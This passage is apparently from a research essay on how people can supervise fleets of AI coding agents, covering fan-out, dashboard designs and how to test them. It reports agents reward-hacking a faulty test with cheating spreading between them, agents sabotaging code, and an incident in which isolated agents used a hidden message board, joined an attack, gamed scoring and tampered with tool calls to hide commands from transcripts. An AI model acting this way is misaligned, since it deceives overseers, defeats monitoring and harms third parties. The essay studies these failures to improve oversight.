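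To see how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Everyone did an easier and a harder 30-minute session. The people were split into four groups of three. The first group worked from a table of times and targets, and the second saw the same information as a timeline. The third had a timeline that also predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. For the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

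Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In the harder session, including waiting time in the calculation of fan-out (the number of agents one person can supervise) lowered the result by 36% for the most automated display and by up to 67% for the others.

People using the display with recommendations did badly in the harder session. They became absorbed in fixing busy periods that the computer had predicted and overlooked drones that needed help right then. With three people per display, this is weak evidence for ranking the four designs, but it suggests that a dashboard's advice about where trouble might occur can distract people from trouble that has already begun.

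### Why the formula fails for software agents

Neglect time is hard to measure even for simple robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured how long simulated robots ran alone before they reached a goal or got stuck. This overestimated how long people would leave them alone, since people stepped in early when they saw trouble coming, or gave the robots only short errands because they didn't trust them. So Olsen and Wood measured activity time instead, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. In their simulation, any robot that was moving was making progress.

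A busy software agent may be making things worse. If the test-suite agent counts as active for its whole six hours and each contact takes four minutes, one person could supervise 90 agents like it. But the silent defect entered at 10:35, after 95 minutes. If neglect time ends there, the formula gives about 25 agents. During the run, nobody would have known to use the second figure, and a four-minute contact might well have missed the defect.

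Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, regaining the context, solving the problem and giving the command. The first two probably take longer as the number of robots grows, which would lower fan-out.

Regaining context is especially slow with agents because their work is mostly text. One developer told Long and colleagues that by the time they returned to the first window, they couldn't remember or find what they had asked the agent to do. In a survey of 16 other developers, 15 had trouble reconstructing agents' decisions and 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing. If recovering context adds six minutes to the four minutes in the example, fan-out falls from six to three, before counting any waiting time. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure this recovery time separately because their software recorded which drone a person was working on,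 but not when the person understood its situation again.

Park and colleagues found in the Reddit discussions that some developers reduce their own interaction time by giving part of the supervision to other agents. This raises the calculated fan-out, but the calculation doesn't account for what the supervising agents miss.

Finally, the formula treats the machines as independent, but coding agents often work on the same files. Fourteen of the 16 developers had experienced overlapping or conflicting edits.

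### Four kinds of fleet display

A *status board* has one card or row per agent. *Project Progress Desk* (2026) applies the idea to all of a user's Claude Code and Codex projects. Long and colleagues' board, also called ParallelPilot, sorts tasks into done, running and next. Running tasks are blue and finished ones are green. When an agent asks a question, hits an error or goes quiet for too long, its card turns yellow and blinks.

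The 16 developers tried ParallelPilot and an ordinary setup for 20 minutes each, with six small programming tasks in each condition:

| | Ordinary setup | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
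| Felt that interventions redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant. People kept more agents busy but didn't feel noticeably better able to steer them. The tool also included a planner that warned when two tasks would edit the same file, so the extra output can't be attributed to the board alone.

The researchers left out code review and checked only that each completed task matched a real change in the code. The 63% gain in speed therefore counts all finished tasks, including any with faults. On this board, the test-suite agent might have turned yellow when the disk filled up. Otherwise it would have stayed blue until 15:00 and then turned green.

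*Sorting by need for attention* puts the agent that most needs a person at the top. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) studies how a computer could calculate where the operator of several robots should look. For software agents, the difficulty is choosing what to sort by. If questions and errors decide the order, an agent that has drifted from its task but asks nothing sinks to the bottom. The order should also depend on independent measures, such as the number of missing tests, and on the time since anyone last looked at the run.

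*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) presents a dashboard that charts agents' states and how often people intervened as a way to manage thousands of agents. At that scale, agents have to be sorted by how much they need attention, because spending four minutes on each of 1,000 agents would take 67 hours. Even when the right agent is listed first, the person may not act. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect an agent's sabotage, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitor warned them.

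*Comparison of similar runs* reveals outliers without a preset limit. If 20 agents each speed up a different test suite and 19 keep every test, the one that loses 3% of its tests stands out. The grid in AgentTrails and the map in Hodoscope both work this way.

A *graph of messages and shared files* shows how agents affect one another. Zhao and colleagues report that AgentGUI lets users group agents into teams that share files. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a layered view of cooperating agents in which a person can correct them and resolve conflicts. Zhou notes that most earlier work on multi-agent systems dealt with the technical side rather than human oversight.

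| Display | What it can miss | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| Status board | A silent defect in an agent that is still running | 16 developers, who finished more work; nobody counted faults |
| Sorting by need | An agent that gives no sign of trouble | Related advice in the drone study, with three people per display |
| Comparison of similar runs | A fault that every run shares | Researchers' own examples only |
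| Graph of messages and files | A channel that nobody records | No known test of fault detection |

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes failures that come from interactions between agents rather than from any single agent. An overseer who reads one trace at a time can miss these failures even after reading every entry.

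In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) produced such a failure under controlled conditions. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The rules forbade code written just to pass that test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code its six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code.

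In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds.

The gap between 44% and 2% alone doesn't prove copying, because agents with cheating neighbors could have differed in other ways. But Vaid also ran experiments that changed only the number of accepted cheats in a team's shared record. One accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating in all three models tested. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 9% to 86%.

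It is much less certain how often this happens in ordinary work. None of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the network experiment, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated when tested in a smaller setting. The tasks were also all programming problems with a deliberately broken test.

An overseer reading a single trace would see an agent read some code, write its own and pass the test. Searching for copied text might not connect the agents that cheated, because in one of the experiments they had all written original code. A graph could connect them by drawing an arrow whenever one agent reads another's work and coloring each agent by the round in which it first cheated. The colors would show the cheating spreading outward from the planted agent. But the graph would need a detector that recognizes the cheat, and the first version of Vaid's automatic detector was right in only 78% of the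 cases it flagged.

An overseer who looks for unusual runs could single out the honest agents here, because in small teams 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat.

Catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. When an overseer rejects a piece of work, a fleet display should therefore list every agent that has already read it.

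### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the incident from the records. About 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it in about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

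The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had AI agents do most of the reading, often by directing further agents, and read selected passages themselves. The most important step was to match messages with the agents that had written and read them. To check for gaps, they picked 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

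This matching revealed an organization that no single transcript could show. One agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Other agents risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments whose results would help the group find ways to fool the test's scoring. Such a run could easily look like a pointless failure to someone who read only that transcript.

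METR also drew a timeline with one line per agent, colored to show when the agent first saw the board, first wrote on it and first took part in the attack. Agents that arrived late went through all three stages quickly. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack soon after it began. A status dashboard would probably have shown most of them as running normally.

The reconstruction has weaknesses that a live fleet display would share. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one didn't state explicitly that an action was plainly deceptive. The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR couldn't rule out that the readers' analysis was deliberately misleading, but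 thought the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without them.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had tampered with tool calls so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. The cases METR found were small tests of the technique, but METR might have missed subtler ones. A fleet display therefore needs some data from outside the transcripts, such as activity recorded by the operating system.

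Speed would be another problem for live monitoring. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over 1,000 messages. A graph of permitted messages would have stayed empty, since these agents weren't supposed to communicate at all. A count of isolated agents that have read something another agent wrote might have worked better. Like the count of missing tests, it should be zero, so the first case could trigger an alert. But this would require logging reads in every system the agents can reach, and METR found that these agents had also communicated through channels outside the main board.

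## Testing whether a display helps

The ParallelPilot study counted finished tasks and the AgentGUI study timed answers to a quiz, so neither shows whether a person would notice that an agent had gone wrong. To test that, researchers need runs with known faults, fault-free runs mixed in, and enough judgments to tell a real improvement from chance.

### Five things to measure

| Measure | How to score it | What a study can overlook without it |
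|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | Share of faulty runs in which the person names the actual fault | Whether the display does its main job |
| False alarms | Share of sound runs that the person rejects | A display that only makes people suspicious |
| Detection delay | Time from the first faulty step to the person's flag | Hours of further work built on the fault |
| Calibration | Stated confidence compared with the share of verdicts that are right | Misses that feel like successes |
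| Correction | Whether the fault is gone after the person intervenes | Faults that people notice but can't repair |

Detection delay is easy to miscalculate because a missed fault has no detection time. Suppose a run contains ten faults. With display A, people catch five of them after 10 minutes each. With display B, they catch the same five just as fast and three more after an hour each. B's average delay is about 29 minutes and A's is 10, so B looks slower even though it is better. A fairer comparison plots the share of faults still undetected at each moment and counts missed faults as undetected until the run ends.

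Drift has no obvious first step either, so scorers have to decide when it began by comparing the agent's actions with what *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls an explicit reference, such as a goal or plan. In the test-suite run, they could measure the delay both from the first retry at 13:10 and from the removal of 36 tests at 14:40.

A test can measure calibration by asking people how likely their verdict is to be right. The score is the average squared gap between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong verdict scores 0.81 if the person was 90% sure and 0.36 if they were 60% sure. Confidence needs its own measure because it can stay the same while detection changes. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed nearly twice as many silent defects in the second round, but their average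 confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

Detecting a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone can correct it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures. In 60 of them, the problem was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop the action in time. In 42, somebody tried to stop the system or take over, but this didn't restore control.

### Why speed, preference and workload are not enough

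Fast reviews, user preference and low workload don't reliably show that a display helps oversight. Reviewers can be fast because they approve everything without reading it. In Wright's convoy experiment, the group that made the best decisions rated its display less usable than the other groups rated theirs. Low workload can even be a warning sign. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites research in which more automation often lowered workload but left people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation failed.

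Asking people how well they understood a run isn't reliable either. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which pools 14 earlier reviews, found that people's ratings of their own awareness were mostly unrelated to how well they answered factual questions. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload instead.

Reviewers' time and effort matter when accuracy is equal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A display that let people catch the same faults with a quarter less reading would be a real improvement.

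### What oversight researchers recommend

In the summer of 2025, computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers spent a week discussing human oversight of AI at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science seminars. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report what they concluded. The group on evaluation recommended comparing interface designs with one another and combining measurements with qualitative analysis. It proposed measures at four levels:

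- the organization, such as costs and documentation
- the overseers, such as knowledge, motivation and cognitive load
- the AI system, especially its performance with and without oversight
- the supporting technology, such as how well it helps people detect problems

For interventions, the group added time to resolution and whether people followed the agreed procedure. The list is sensible but doesn't rank the measures by importance, so a designer could report lower cognitive load and leave out detection.

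In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a later paper by seminar participants, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) do set a priority, judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding standards: the person can take over when the AI fails, the person detects its errors, or the person and the AI together do better than either alone. They still list evaluation as an open problem.

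The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check for it. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer received training. An empirical test would check whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them. Such a test takes expertise and money, its result may not carry over to another setting, and it is unclear how often to repeat it as the AI and the staff change. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using empirical tests where a checklist gives no clear answer. A checklist seems unlikely to give a clear answer about a display meant to help people notice faults.

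### Planting faults

The most direct way to count misses is to plant faults in runs and see who finds them.

The choice of faults can determine the result. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, success depended heavily on the task, which their pilot hadn't revealed. Researchers can reduce this problem by using many faults taken from real runs, but somebody had to find those faults first, so the best-hidden ones will be missing.

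People also behave differently when they suspect a test. One participant in that study learned of a failure in the first round, said it "made me think there might be a trap in the questions", and then checked more thoroughly. Long stretches of sound work should make people less suspicious, but also lengthen the study.

Editing a fault into a recorded trace can leave inconsistencies. If a researcher changes the test count at 14:40 but a later log still shows the old total, an attentive participant will catch the editing mistake instead of the fault. It is safer to introduce the fault while the agent is running and let the agent continue, so that the rest of the trace reflects the fault.

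### Freezing the display

A count of misses doesn't reveal whether people never saw the evidence or saw it and misunderstood it. Endsley's *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique*, or SAGAT, can separate the two. The researcher stops a simulation at unpredictable moments, hides the displays and asks questions with factual answers. If a replay of the test-suite run stopped at 14:45, the questions might be:

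| Level of awareness | Question |
|---|---|
| Perceiving | How many tests ran in the latest test run? |
| Understanding | Which of the developer's requirements does this affect? |
| Projecting | What will the suite show if someone breaks a feature that only the moved tests cover? |

*Measuring Situation Awareness* found more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for any of the other 37 tools it covers. In one analysis of 152 studies, SAGAT detected the difference researchers expected in 85.5% of them, compared with 64% for a rival method that asks questions while the task continues. However, much of this evidence comes from Endsley herself, and the comparison depends on the expected differences being real.

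*Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) reported two studies in which the pauses didn't disturb the work, and none of 11 later studies found harm to performance or workload. Reviewers still disagree about whether a pause changes what people pay attention to afterwards.

For drift, a worse problem is that people learn from the questions what to watch. Anyone asked how many tests ran will track that number from then on. Researchers can avoid this by asking only after participants give their final verdict on the run, or by questioning a separate group. Hiding the screen also makes the exercise partly a memory test, which understates the benefit of a display that keeps the original count in view.

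Knowing the facts doesn't guarantee a good decision either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. Results are also hard to compare because there is no standard measure of awareness, as Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) point out in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*. SAGAT is therefore most useful for explaining why a display worked or failed, after a count of faults has shown whether it worked.

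### Measuring over months

A field study gives some teams the new display and follows them through their ordinary work. The stakes are real, problems occur as often as they normally do, and the study lasts long enough for the novelty to wear off.

Its main weakness is that nobody knows how many faults people missed. Some surface weeks later as bugs, and others never do. Agents also change during the study. In the pull-request data, this made it impossible to tell whether people had habituated or the code had improved. Teams that volunteer for a new display may also already be more careful than other teams.

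Assigning displays to teams at random deals with the last problem and, if both groups use the same agents, largely with the second. Independent auditors can address the first by examining a random sample of runs, but this quickly becomes expensive. If 2% of runs are faulty and the study needs 390 faulty runs per display, the auditors must review 19,500 runs per display, and they will still miss some faults.

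### How many judgments a study needs

The figure of 390 comes from a standard calculation. Suppose people catch a share p₁ of faults with the old display and p₂ with the new one, and p̄ is the average of the two. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and accept a 5% chance of a false positive when there is none. With a two-sided test, the number of judgments of faulty runs needed per display is:

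n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Rise in detection | Independent judgments per display |
|---|---|
| 30% to 65% | about 31 |
| 40% to 60% | about 97 |
| 40% to 50% | about 390 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed to detect it. The first row matches the gain in the Trace2Flow study, which had 23 judgments per condition. The final study of the requirement list had 24 wrong answers per interface, so it could reliably detect only a rise from 54% to about 90%. It found no improvement, but it could have missed a moderate one.

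These numbers assume independent judgments, and several judgments by one person aren't independent. A careful reviewer tends to do well on all of them, so the sixth judgment reveals less than the first. If each person uses one display and makes m judgments, and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person, the required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With six judgments per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so the study needs 780 judgments from 130 people per display instead of 390 from 65. Adding more judgments per person helps less and less, because at this correlation even a thousand judgments by one person give no more information than five independent ones. The study would need at least 78 people per display, however many judgments each person made.

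In *Looks Fine to Me*, 16 of the 35 people with two silent-defect results caught one defect and missed the other. About 17 would have done so if a person's two results were unrelated. This suggests a correlation near zero, but 0.2 is also plausible with a sample this small. The correlation may well be higher for a display that some people open every hour and others never open.

If every participant uses both displays, differences in skill cancel out and the study needs fewer people. But someone who learns they missed a fault with the first display may check more carefully with the second. Faults also vary, as people do. If all participants judge the same six faults, adding participants makes the result more precise for those six but provides little evidence about others.

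### A trial for slow drift

A trial of whether a drift display helps people notice an agent's drift could look like this:

| Element | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Runs | Recorded coding runs of about six hours, replayed at their original speed, four at a time |
| Sessions | Ten full working days per person, alongside other work |
| Prevalence | 2 of each person's 40 runs drift (5%), neither in the first two days |
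| Faults | 60 different drifting runs, covering goal, scope, standards and methods |
| Control | A plain viewer with the instruction, a message list and search |
| New display | The same viewer plus charts with a fixed baseline |
| Automatic checks alone | The measures behind the charts, with preset limits and no person |
| People | About 60 per display, assigned at random |
| Main outcome | Drift correctly identified within an hour of the first broken requirement, reported with false alarms |

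Participants need the other work because people in Parasuraman's simulator became complacent only when they had something else to do. The two days without drift give participants time to learn that the agents are usually right. The real prevalence of drift in six-hour runs is unknown, so 5% is a compromise between realism and cost.

If each person makes two judgments, sixty people per display are enough to detect a rise from 40% to 60%. Detecting that rise takes 97 independent judgments per display, or about 116 if each person's two judgments have a correlation of 0.2.

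Some of the runs without drift should include legitimate phase changes or changes the user approved, since these are likely to cause false alarms. The people designing the charts should not see the drifting runs first, or they will choose measures that happen to fit those runs. Two experts with access to the whole run should independently identify when each drift began.

To measure what the person contributes, researchers would compare people with the automatic checks on the same 60 runs, setting the checks' limits so that they raise as many false alarms as people do with the new display. Suppose people catch 40% of the drifting runs with the plain viewer and 60% with the charts. If the checks alone catch 45%, people are catching some runs that the checks miss. If the checks catch 75%, the charts are still better than the plain viewer, but people are overlooking or dismissing signals that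 a program would have acted on. The organization would then do better to let the checks pause the agent and call someone. The comparison is rough with 60 runs, since catching half of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 37% to 63%.

A replay can't respond to an intervention, so testing whether participants can correct the agent takes a separate step. When a participant flags a run, they write the message they would send to the agent. The researchers then restart the agent from its saved state at that moment and send the message. They repeat this several times because agents don't always respond the same way. A scorer who doesn't know which display the participant used judges whether the agent returned to its instructions.

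The trial would take up part of 120 people's attention for two weeks, and they would still have less at stake than in their own projects. It would also be too small to detect a modest benefit, since detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would require about 235 people per display.
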